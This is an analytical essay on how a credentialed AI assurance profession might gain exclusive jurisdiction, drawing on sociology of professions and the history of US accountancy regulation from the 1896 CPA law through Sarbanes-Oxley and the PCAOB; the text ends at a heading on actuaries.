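# How a credentialed AI assurance profession could form and win jurisdiction

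## What an AI assurance profession is and how occupations gain exclusive work

AI assurance is the work of examining an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting a finding that other people rely on. A bank that buys a lending model may want to know whether it treats applicants alike. An insurer may want to know whether a developer protects its models from theft. Neither can easily check for itself, so someone else has to check and sign the finding. Accountants do this for company accounts and engineers do it for bridges, and in both cases the public has a fair idea of who is entitled to sign. An AI assurance profession would claim a similar right to sign findings about AI, and would have some test of entry, shared standards of work and a way to expel members who do the work badly.

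No AI assurance profession exists, though the law has begun to require the work it would do. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies Illinois as the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the largest of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Nobody licenses such auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the practice "does not yet exist" in their strict sense, which requires outsiders with deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards. They found scattered voluntary assessments instead. Most evaluators had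 the same access as an ordinary user, and the few with more worked under confidential contracts. Several of the co-authors work for groups that would sell or perform audits, so they have an interest in the field's growth, but their description of its present state is unflattering to those groups.

### Three jobs under one word

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word "audit" loosely. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 that dealt with how the parts of an AI system work together. About two thirds of the 58 proposed a way to audit instead of applying an existing one. These documents cover only one part of the field, and the searches ended in November 2024. The paper also cites earlier surveys of the whole field, which found that work called AI auditing often lacks independence from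 the party being examined, a basic condition in aircraft certification.

At least three different jobs go by that name, and they call for different people.

One task for an AI auditor is to check whether a company followed its own safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it will find and limit severe risks. Suppose a framework commits the developer to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and to have a named executive sign off on the result. The auditor asks for the test logs, compares their dates with the release date, looks for the signature, interviews staff about skipped steps and decides whether any departure was serious enough to report. This is ordinary audit work, and it takes someone who can trace records, judge internal controls, read legal text and question a client's explanations politely. The auditor also needs technical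 knowledge where the framework is vague, because checking a promise of "adequate" safeguards requires some idea of what an adequate safeguard looks like. The weakness of this kind of audit is that a developer with an undemanding framework can pass.

Testing whether a model is dangerous is closer to laboratory science. The tester has to find out what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or walk a novice through a hazardous procedure, and must design the test as well as run it. The model may have seen the test questions during training, or the test may not measure the ability it appears to measure. Brundage and colleagues add that the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures, depend on the skill of the team. So a team that finds nothing could have missed failures that testers with more skill, access or time would find. The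 job needs machine-learning engineers and people who understand experimental design, along with specialists in biology or computer security. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, recommended outside assessors particularly for highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise to do the testing itself.

The third job is certifying a management system, usually against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, covering its policies, risk process and documents. An assessor compares each requirement with what the organisation does and issues a certificate if they match. This takes the skills of a quality assessor who knows the standard well. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring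 model that picks candidates unfairly, which an assessor of the management system will not catch.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives auditors more than one of these jobs, because it requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. According to Brown, the big accounting firms that took part could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk process and followed it. They struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any accepted criteria, and each firm had to make up its own. Brown runs an audit firm and helped lobby for the European Commission's approach, so the admission that firms struggled with the technical work is more credible than the praise for their procedural work.

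For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurer needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. Fifteen interviews cannot settle the right mix, but the disagreement would make sense if some interviewees had in mind an examination of paperwork and others an examination of software. Groves and colleagues concluded that any certificate should have separate tracks for separate specialisms.

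### Registration, certification, licensure, accreditation

People in this debate use four terms for official recognition almost interchangeably, but only one of them excludes outsiders by law.

Registration is entry on an official list, with little or no test of competence. In Britain, anyone who opens a café must register with the local council, and the council cannot refuse. Illinois has a registration rule for AI developers themselves. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee.

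Certification is a credential showing that a person, firm or system met some standard. People and firms without it may still do the work. In most US states, a mechanic with no certificate can repair your brakes, but you can choose one who has a certificate.

Licensure is a legal ban on doing an occupation's work, or using its title, without the state's permission. Someone who practises medicine without a licence breaks the law even if the patients do well.

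Accreditation is recognition that an organisation is competent to test or certify others. For example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national accreditation body, checks the methods and staff of a hospital laboratory that analyses blood samples before accrediting it.

AI assurance has so far progressed only to certification. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers a certificate in AI auditing, and Brown's firm sells another. Illinois lawmakers included neither in their audit clause. The interviewees in *Going pro?* disagreed about who should issue such certificates, and some doubted that certificates would make practice uniform enough to improve it. The word "certificate" can also mislead. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a company's management system has been checked, and it has no information about any particular auditor's qualifications.

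An occupation can gain nearly exclusive work without a licence if a statute or the large buyers accept only its members' signatures. Sociologists have long studied how occupations reach that position, and their main answers disagree in ways that matter for AI assurance.

### Abbott: occupations compete for work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott gives the fullest account of how occupations gain exclusive work in *The System of Professions* (1988). The book focuses on the tie between an occupation and a kind of work, which Abbott calls jurisdiction. Earlier writers had mostly followed one profession at a time through a standard sequence of school, association, code of ethics and licence. Abbott studied professions in England, France and America together, as rivals, and argued that one occupation's gain is often another's loss.

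Abbott divides professional work into three acts. Diagnosis sorts a messy case into a category the profession knows, treatment is what the profession does about cases in that category, and inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection is not obvious. If a model scores 60 per cent on a test of virology knowledge, deciding whether that counts as a dangerous capability is diagnosis, issuing a qualified opinion or recommending a delay is treatment, and the argument from the score to the opinion is inference. Abbott thought the amount of inference determines how securely a profession holds its work. If the work requires too little, a clerk with a checklist can take it over, and if it requires too much, outsiders cannot see why the conclusion follows and the profession has trouble showing that it knows anything. Management-system certification looks vulnerable to takeover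 by clerks with checklists. Dangerous-capability testing is hard for outsiders to follow, because the step from a test score to a statement about the world still rests heavily on the tester's judgement.

On this theory, an occupation needs more than skill at the work. It also has to ask others to recognise its right to the work, in the workplace, in public opinion and in law. In the workplace, the claim rests on who does the job day to day, and boundaries blur as people pick up one another's skills. In public opinion, the occupation claims to be the one people naturally turn to. In law, the claim becomes a formal right through statutes, courts and agencies, and that right is slow to win and hard to take away. The groups that now test frontier models have something of a workplace claim through their contracts with developers. Illinois lawmakers have created the task and asked that whoever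 does it be competent, but they have not said which occupation it belongs to.

Full control is only one way for such a contest to end. Abbott describes several settlements that fall short of it:

- Subordination, where one occupation works under another's direction, as nurses long did under doctors. An accounting firm that signed the audit opinion and hired model testers as its specialists would have this arrangement with them.
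- Divided labour, where two occupations split the work between them. Accountants might take the checks on frameworks and controls while laboratories took the models.
- An advisory role, where one occupation may comment on or try to modify what another does without controlling it. This is roughly where outside evaluators stand today, since a developer can read their findings and release the model anyway.

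He adds two more. In one, an occupation keeps control of the theory while others practise, and in the other, rivals do similar work for different kinds of client.

Abbott also counts an occupation as a profession only if it has abstract knowledge that it can apply to new problems. A 2019 review of *The System of Professions* quotes the phrase "using abstract knowledge to annex new areas". By that measure AI assurance is in a weak position, because so many of its criteria are made afresh for each engagement. The review draws a related lesson for librarians, another loosely bounded group, that occupations that cannot agree on their own name and vocabulary are vulnerable to neighbouring occupations. It also notes that Abbott's theory can show where a contest will break out but cannot predict who will win, because it has many variables and no way to weigh them.

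### Larson and Power: two reasons for suspicion

Magali Sarfatti Larson had offered a less comfortable reading a decade earlier, in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977). She saw a profession as a project in which members try to build and control a market for their expertise, and to turn scarce knowledge into income and social standing. Buyers cannot inspect a professional service before they buy it, so the profession standardises the sellers through common schooling, common examinations and a title. Once buyers accept that only people with the title offer the real thing, whoever controls the schooling and examinations controls the supply, and state backing makes that control hard to escape.

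Abbott would ask which rival occupation a licence shut out, while Larson would ask how it affected prices and whom it kept from entering. A counterargument to Larson is that buyers who cannot judge quality will drift towards the cheapest or most agreeable auditor, and careful auditors will go out of business unless something limits entry. The same rule can both restrict competition and protect quality. One way to separate these effects is to check whether the entry requirement matches the skills the work needs. By that test, it would be hard to defend requiring an accounting degree to test whether a model can write malicious software, or a machine-learning doctorate to check signatures on a release form.

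In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power raised a doubt about auditing itself, whoever does it. The book deals with the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts into hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors who cannot inspect everything inspect the organisation's own controls instead, and the organisation learns to produce the records that auditors like to see. Power called auditing "an active process of making things auditable", a phrase that Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) apply to AI in *Can AI be Auditable?* He thought an audit could become a ritual that runs alongside the real work without changing it, or the real work could shift towards whatever leaves a paper trail. Scandals do not necessarily correct this, because the public usually responds to a failed audit by demanding more audits.

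The warning applies most directly to management-system certificates and to checks of a framework that the developer wrote, because in both the auditor starts from the company's paperwork. It applies less to direct testing, although a developer who knows the test can train towards it. In September 2026 *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, similarly warned that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. This is plausible, since Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, list among the benefits to a developer that an audit could serve as evidence in court.

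Some evidence suggests that AI assurance can be more than a ritual. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testing institutes in Britain and the United States examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But those institutes were public bodies that tested models directly and had no fee at stake, so their results don't show that a private firm checking a client's documents would achieve the same.

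### Three routes and five tests

An occupation without exclusive work can try to get it in three main ways.

Under state licensing, a legislature forbids people to do or sign the audits without permission from a public agency, which sets the conditions and can withdraw the permission. Some recent bills would have the state license or designate organisations instead of individuals, usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Licensing also requires an agency to define competence, which practitioners still disagree about.

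Under self-regulation, practitioners form a body to govern themselves. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups. Its *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* gives a reasonable list of what such a body would have to do: publish its membership criteria and vet applicants against them, keep a public list of members, take complaints, protect whistleblowers, investigate, and remove members when necessary. The early candidates are some way short of this. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is still developing a code of conduct, and the UK government, through its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), started a consortium to work on a code of ethics and a skills framework.

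The remaining route, which Brown favors, is for an existing profession to take over AI assurance. Accountants already have a general standard for examining things other than accounts, the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000. Under it, an independent practitioner weighs evidence against criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, then gives an opinion with a stated level of assurance. It comes with independence rules, firm-level quality control and report formats. Brown argues that the AI field wastes effort by reinventing all this and should work on criteria instead. Brown concedes that competence is the weak point, because people often have assurance training or the ability to evaluate a model, but not both.

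In practice, occupations combine these routes. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies. It would set standards subject to government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Asking the same five questions about every occupation, whether it deals with accounts, pensions, bridges or AI models, helps to tell the routes apart.

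1. Who sets entry? The answer may be a state board, the members themselves, a training company or nobody. Larson's suspicion applies with most force when the people already inside decide how many may join them.

2. Who writes the standards? There are two sets, one for how an auditor must work and another for what the audited party must meet. If the audited company writes the second set, the strictness of the first counts for much less.

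3. Who pays? Groves and colleagues reserve "third party" for a reviewer with no contract with the organisation under review, and call a reviewer with such a contract a second party. By that definition the auditor whom an Illinois developer hires and pays is a second party, although the statute uses the other term. They admit that the line is often unclear in practice.

4. Who disciplines? A code of ethics has little effect unless some person or body can investigate a bad audit and end a career over it. It also matters whether that body depends for its income on the people it may have to punish.

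5. Who must rely on the finding? A law can make a lender, a regulator or a court treat a signed opinion as necessary, or nobody may be bound to take any notice of it. Where somebody must rely on it, the auditor has steady work and a reason to fear being wrong, because people who lose money or suffer harm by relying on a bad opinion may have grounds to sue.

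## Public accountants: a state licence, a required audit and the end of self-regulation

American accountants, the closest precedent for AI assurance, obtained a protected title in 1896, but no law required companies to hire them until 1933. They policed themselves until 2002, when Congress gave that job to a public overseer.

### A protected title

In the 1890s anyone in New York could set up as an accountant. Leading practitioners had formed the American Association of Public Accountants in 1887, but it had little influence without a statute behind it. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *First CPA Comes Home* (1998), Frank Broaker, one of the association's officers, sued a client in 1893 over his fee for straightening out its books. He had charged $3 an hour and the client thought the work was worth $1. The jury sided with Broaker, but he expected such disputes to continue until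 the state recognised accountants as professionals. The association's bill for this recognition failed in the state Senate in 1895 and passed the next year, after Broaker had argued for it before committees of both houses.

Davies, in *Accountancy; Accountants' department; Profession of accountancy; State Board of Examiners*, reprinted the new law in full for bankers. The law created the title of certified public accountant (CPA). An applicant had to be over 21, of good moral character, and a US citizen or on the way to becoming one. The regents of the state university ran the examination, issued the certificates and could revoke them after a hearing. Anyone else who used the title or the letters committed a misdemeanour, but people without a certificate could still keep and audit books for pay. The credential was close to what the previous section called certification, except that the state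 awarded it and could prosecute impostors.

The first examiners had not passed an examination themselves, because none had existed. The regents appointed Broaker; Charles Haskins, a partner in an accounting firm; and Charles Sprague, the president of a savings bank. So a man who had lobbied for the title helped to decide who received it. From 1898 every examiner had to be a CPA. The regents could also excuse people from the examination if they had practised for more than a year and applied within a year of the act. Webster, in *Some Early Accountancy Examiners*, counted 644 certificates that seven states issued between 1896 and 1905, most of them without an examination. Webster thought this was proper, and it is hard to see how else to begin. Anyone who founds a credential for AI auditors will face the same difficulty and have to decide how long to admit experienced people without a test.

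Other states quickly copied the idea. The Maryland General Assembly's *An Act to regulate the Practice of the Profession of Public Accountant* (1900) followed New York's wording closely but had the governor issue the certificate. By 1923 every state had a CPA law, according to *Each state has passed legislation recognizing the CPA designation*, a short history from North Carolina's association of CPAs (NCACPA).

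Control over the practice itself came later. In 1896, the journal that carried Davies's article had predicted that it would come, following the model of law and medicine. New York's present statute (New York State Education Department, *Article 149*) reserves both the title and the practice of public accountancy for licence holders.

### A required audit

A professional title does not bring in work by itself. No general federal law required American companies to hire an auditor in the 1920s, and most of the early pressure came from the New York Stock Exchange. Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, gives the exchange more credit than Congress for the growth of auditing. From April 1932 the exchange asked companies applying for a listing to promise independent audits of their annual accounts, and by the following year 85 per cent of its listed companies had them.

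In 1933, after the stock market crash, Congress was writing a law to govern the sale of new securities, and the drafters had barely thought about audits. The SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* describes early drafts that required an audit only where the government doubted a company's figures. A later version would have had government employees audit every company that issued securities.

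Colonel Arthur Carter, who ran Haskins & Sells and was president of the New York State Society of CPAs, argued against using government auditors before the Senate banking committee. He said that public accountants would do the work better than the average government agency, that the country had about 15,000 CPAs, and that most listed companies already used independent auditors. Carter explained that public accountants audited the companies' own controllers, and when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants, he answered "our conscience."

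The committee dropped the government auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator that Congress created the following year, later said that the senators had weighed this decision at length. Wiesen read the transcript and concluded that Congress had given accountants the work with little thought. The accountants' own institute published the study, though it had little to gain from that finding. Carter had to give the 85 per cent figure twice, senators repeated questions he had already answered, and the chairman hurried him along after fewer than eight pages of testimony on the subject. In 1934 Robert Healy, the chief counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, told the committee that a federal licence for accountants might be a good idea. The chairman answered that the committee already had enough to deal with.

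The Securities Act of 1933 required an independent accountant to certify the financial statements of a company selling securities to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the SEC require audited annual reports from listed companies. This history fits Abbott's account of jurisdiction, because accountants were already doing the audits and Congress wrote the existing arrangement into law with little discussion of the alternatives.

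Accountants won the CPA title and the required audit separately, from different legislators and with different arguments. They told state politicians that the public needed protection from incompetent accountants, while Carter told Congress that investors needed an independent check on companies. Either effort could have succeeded without the other. CPAs had a title for 37 years with no guaranteed clients, and the 1933 Act accepted an independent "public or certified accountant", so in principle people without the state title could do the federal work.

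AI auditors are getting a required audit before a licence, at least in Illinois, where developers must hire an auditor but no professional title shows who is qualified. Accountants had time to build large firms and write textbooks before a federal law depended on them. Robert Montgomery's *Auditing Theory and Practice*, first published in 1912, was in its fourth edition by 1933.

The required audits also carried legal risk. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled in *Ultramares v. Touche* that a lender who relied on a careless audit could not recover its losses from the auditor for negligence. The 1933 Act let investors in newly issued securities sue the auditor over false statements it had certified, and the auditor had to prove it had taken reasonable care. William O. Douglas, whom Wiesen names as one of the principal drafters, wrote that the accountant's duty now came from serving investors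 and no longer from the relationship with the employer.

### McKesson and Robbins: auditors who never visited the warehouse

The SEC had the power to write accounting standards but not the staff, so it left most of the detail to the profession. The weakness of this arrangement became clear in 1938, when a fraud was exposed at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. Its president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had invented a trade in crude drugs with his brothers' help, and about $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets did not exist. Price Waterhouse had approved the accounts year after year.

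McKesson & Robbins's auditors had checked the paperwork for the company's drugs without inspecting them, and had not written to the customers who supposedly owed it money. The SEC found that accountants generally recommended both checks and frequently made them, but that the profession did not require either. An auditor could therefore follow the rules and still certify accounts listing inventory that did not exist. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants made both checks a normal part of an audit, which they still are.

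Power argued that scandals tend to produce more auditing without making it better. The McKesson and Robbins scandal is a partial exception, since auditors afterwards inspected the goods as well as the records. The nearest equivalent in AI assurance would be a rule requiring auditors to test the model themselves, not just read the developer's account of its own tests.

Accountants did not start out with settled standards. In 1933 Healy, who was to help administer the new law, admitted to the Senate that he did not know what auditors did, and a standard form of audit report came only in 1934. *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today, gives a more flattering history. It argues that AI developers fail three tests of independence that accountants have applied for a century: the auditor must be independent of the company, have unrestricted access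 to its records, and apply a standard that someone else has set. Its criticism of developers who grade their own models is fair. AI auditors could begin required work with immature standards, as accountants did, but gaps in the accountants' standards led to losses for McKesson's investors.

After the scandal, the profession kept control of its own discipline. A witness for the accountants told a Senate hearing in 1940 that they had undertaken "to police our own profession" and that he knew of no breach of its ethical rules that it had failed to deal with (U.S. Senate, *Investment Trusts and Investment Companies*, 1940).

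### Peer review, 1977 to 2002

Congress trusted the profession less in the 1970s, after several large companies with recent clean audits failed. A Senate subcommittee under Lee Metcalf criticised the dominance of the biggest accounting firms and considered whether the government should set auditing standards itself. The accountants' institute, by then called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), offered to improve its self-regulation instead, and in 1977 it set up a section for firms that audited listed companies.

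Every three years each member firm had to have a peer review. Another accounting firm, or a team that the institute assembled, read the firm's quality-control policies and checked a sample of its audit files to see whether staff had followed the policies. The reviewers then published an opinion on the system as a whole, with a letter of comments if they had found lesser problems. A Public Oversight Board of five members, most of them from outside the profession, monitored the programme, and its staff inspected the reviewers' work.

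The reviewers understood auditing, which an outside inspector might not, but they had little reason to be harsh, because a firm that failed a rival one year might be reviewed by that rival the next. The Public Oversight Board could criticise firms but could not punish them or compel them to hand over documents, and the firms' dues funded it. In 2000, when the SEC wanted the board to examine whether firms were obeying independence rules, the institute's section refused to pay for the reviews. None of the largest firms failed a peer review during the programme.

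Arthur Andersen had audited Enron, an energy-trading company, for 16 years when Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Deloitte & Touche had peer-reviewed Andersen that year and concluded that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance of good work. Andersen published the result in January 2002, and the Public Oversight Board resolved to disband the same month.

### Enron's auditor and its fees

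Enron had moved debts and losses into partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. When it corrected its accounts in November 2001, it removed almost $600 million of profit reported since 1997. Andersen had approved the original figures.

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The other services meant that Andersen staff advised on transactions that their colleagues then had to audit. The firm earned $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships at the centre of the scandal, according to the investigation by Enron's own directors. The extra fees also made Andersen reluctant to lose Enron as a client. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, a technical specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting,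 and the firm took him off the account after Enron complained.

It is less clear that the consulting money was the decisive cause. The $25 million audit fee alone would have given Andersen a strong reason to keep the client happy. A ban on consulting removes only part of the conflict of interest, because the company being audited still pays the auditor.

Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Clients were already leaving, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

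### What Congress changed in 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed in July 2002, replaced the profession's self-regulation for audits of listed companies. It left private firms in charge of the audits themselves. Its rules on independence deal with several ways in which a client can influence an auditor:

- Banned services. An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets, run its internal audit, or act as its manager, lawyer or broker. Services that remain legal, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee.
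- Partner rotation. The partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must leave the account after five years. The firm can stay for as long as the client wants it.
- Cooling-off. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.
- Audit committees. A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, which takes the decision away from the executives who prepared the figures.

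Some of the safeguards proposed for AI auditing go further than the Act. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people who leave a developer could not immediately audit it. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and standard contract terms that would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. In a small field where the same researchers move between laboratories and evaluators, movement from developer to auditor matters at least as much as movement from auditor to client, which Congress restricted.

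Companies still pay their own auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley, although a different group of directors approves the fee. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat later tested what happens when companies don't pay their auditors directly.

The Act's largest change was a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is a non-profit corporation controlled by the SEC, which appoints its five members and must approve its budget and standards. Only two of the five may be or have been CPAs, so accountants cannot form a majority. Any firm that audits a listed company must register with the board, follow its auditing standards and open its files to the board's inspectors. They visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. The board can fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing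 listed companies.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. Congress chose this so that the board would not depend on dues from accounting firms, as the Public Oversight Board had. State boards still decide who becomes a CPA.

### Did the inspections improve audits?

Better audits are hard to measure, because a good audit and a poor one usually end in the same short opinion. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked instead at whether investors put more trust in company accounts once inspections began. When a company announces its annual earnings, its share price moves according to how far the figure differs from what analysts forecast. In simplified form,

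share-price reaction = a + b × earnings surprise,

where the reaction is the abnormal return over three days and the surprise is the actual earnings per share minus the median forecast. The multiplier b is called the earnings response coefficient. If investors believe the figures more, the same surprise should move the price further, whether the news is good or bad.

The PCAOB phased in its inspections, with limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003 and full inspections of all large firms from 2004. For companies with large auditors, Gipper and colleagues compared the change in b with the change for foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the board was not yet inspecting. They estimated a rise of almost 20 per cent, about as large as the fall in b around major accounting scandals. Small firms had their first inspections at different points over three years,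 so the researchers also compared firms that had been inspected with those still waiting, and again found a significant rise.

The small-firm result helps separate this effect from those of Sarbanes-Oxley's other changes, because little of the rest of the Act took effect on the same dates. The effect was also stronger among companies exempt from the Act's new audit of internal controls, and it was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, whose investors had the most reason to want reassurance.

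This is good evidence that the inspections increased trust, though investors can also trust unreliable accounts. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz had been an adviser to it, but the board did not fund the study. Phillip Lamoreaux provided more direct evidence in 2016 by comparing foreign auditors that the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, which suggests they were more willing to report bad news.

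### The overseer in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB solved the problem of depending on accounting firms for money, but it depends heavily on politicians. In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have closed the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, decided that the provision could not go into a bill that needed only a simple majority, the Journal of Accountancy reported in *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*.

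The board survived, but the SEC replaced its leadership. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July. Paul Atkins, the chair of the SEC, spoke of accepting an offer to resign, according to *SEC Chief Atkins Ousts Williams as PCAOB Chair Amid Regulatory Shift* (Ho, 2025). But Reuters' *US audit watchdog chief tells staff she has been asked to resign* (2025) quoted an email in which Williams told staff that Atkins had asked for her resignation. The SEC later removed four of the five board members and named Demetrios Logothetis as chair, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC could remove them freely because the Supreme Court, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), had struck down a clause that let it dismiss members only for serious cause.

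The board's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. The SEC cut the levy on companies and brokers by 18.4 per cent to $306 million, and the chair's pay by 52 per cent, according to CFO Dive. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, about an eighth below the 2025 figure, but the SEC must still approve it (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

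The new board is also changing how it works. In April 2026 Logothetis said inspectors should use the firms' own risk assessments to decide which audits to examine (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). He thought this might let them inspect more audits. It would also give firms some influence over what the inspectors look at. In August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It also proposed to drop a rule that the largest firms must have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

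Supporters of a smaller PCAOB can cite its inspection results. In the board's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a member noted that inspectors had found lower rates of deficient audits in both 2024 and 2025. The previous leadership had used rising rates to justify a larger budget, so the member asked whether falling rates should justify a smaller one. The question is fair, but the rate also depends on which audits inspectors choose and how closely they examine them, and firms may have improved because they expected to be inspected.

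The PCAOB is a mixed precedent for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want. Government approval of the new body's standards would protect it from capture by the auditors, but an administration that wanted weaker oversight of AI could use the same power.

### Does a harder licence make better accountants?

The PCAOB regulates audit firms, and the states regulate who may become an accountant. Economists also disagree about whether entry rules deserve Larson's suspicion. Hayne Leland and Carl Shapiro showed how a minimum standard can protect buyers of a credence good, whose quality they cannot judge even after buying it. Milton Friedman shared Larson's suspicion and thought that licensing hardly improves quality. The answer matters because nearly 30 per cent of American workers are in licensed occupations.

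Accounting provides an unusually good test. CPAs traditionally needed 120 semester hours of college, about four years. In the 1980s, while Congress was asking why auditors had missed problems at failing banks, the AICPA promoted a 150-hour requirement, which Florida had adopted in 1983. In 1988, 84 per cent of the AICPA's voting members backed the same rule for new members, and the states followed over the next 25 years.

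Most states left their requirements for accounting and business courses unchanged when they added the extra year of study, so candidates could fill the additional 30 hours with subjects other than accounting or business. In Oklahoma, a bill requiring graduate courses failed after four-year universities lobbied against it. It passed after legislators loosened the wording.

Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used the different adoption dates to compare universities in states that had the rule with those in states that did not yet have it. The number of first-time CPA examination candidates fell by 15 per cent. The drop included the strongest candidates, those who passed all four parts at one sitting, as well as weaker ones. Barrios suggests that able students have other careers open to them and give up more by spending another year in college.

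He then followed the careers of more than 23,000 CPAs in 11 states through the résumés they had posted online. Accountants who qualified under the rule did not get promoted faster, become partners sooner or stay longer with their firms. They were no more likely to remain in public accounting, and their writing was no better.

Résumés are an imperfect measure, as Barrios admits, because people choose what to post and promotion is not the same as careful auditing. Accountants with a master's degree were promoted faster, though, so the data could show a difference where one existed. Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, found that the rule also reduced entry 13 per cent more among minority candidates than among others, and the evidence pointed to family income as the reason.

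States have begun to relax the rule. Ohio passed a law in January 2025 that lets candidates qualify with a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and the examination. Virginia, Texas and more than a dozen others have since made similar changes, and in 2025 the AICPA and the national association of state boards rewrote their model law to allow the same route.

The study shows that one additional hurdle, which measured time in college instead of skill at the work, cut the supply of accountants without visible improvement. It doesn't show that licensing accountants is useless, since every candidate still had to pass the examination. Legislators who license AI auditors will be tempted to add similar hurdles, because a degree is easier to specify than competence in testing models. A mistake would also do more harm in AI assurance, which has very few people, than in accountancy, which had tens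 of thousands of entrants.

### When practitioners run the licensing board

Practitioners usually sit on the boards that license them, as they have in accountancy since New York required its examiners to be CPAs. A dispute about teeth whitening in North Carolina set the legal limits of this arrangement. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Around 2003, non-dentists began whitening teeth in salons and shopping malls for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, which sent at least 47 letters telling these businesses and their suppliers to stop, although state law did not mention teeth whitening. Most of the businesses complied, and the Federal Trade Commission charged the board with violating antitrust law.

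The board replied that it was part of the state, and that federal competition law does not apply to a state's own acts. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected this defence by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates has immunity only when the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be active in the same market. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the board was plainly a state agency and that the majority had not explained how many practitioners amount to control or who counts as active.

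A state that created a licensing board for AI auditors would have to plan for lawsuits against the board. Suppose most of its members came from firms that sell audits to frontier developers, and they ruled that university laboratories could not test models for a fee without a licence. The laboratories could sue the board for restraining competition unless a state official outside the industry had reviewed the ruling and had the power to overturn it. The state could instead give most of the seats to people who do not sell audits, but the field is small, and many people with enough technical knowledge to judge an auditor work for the developers.

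## Actuaries: a role written into insurance and pension law

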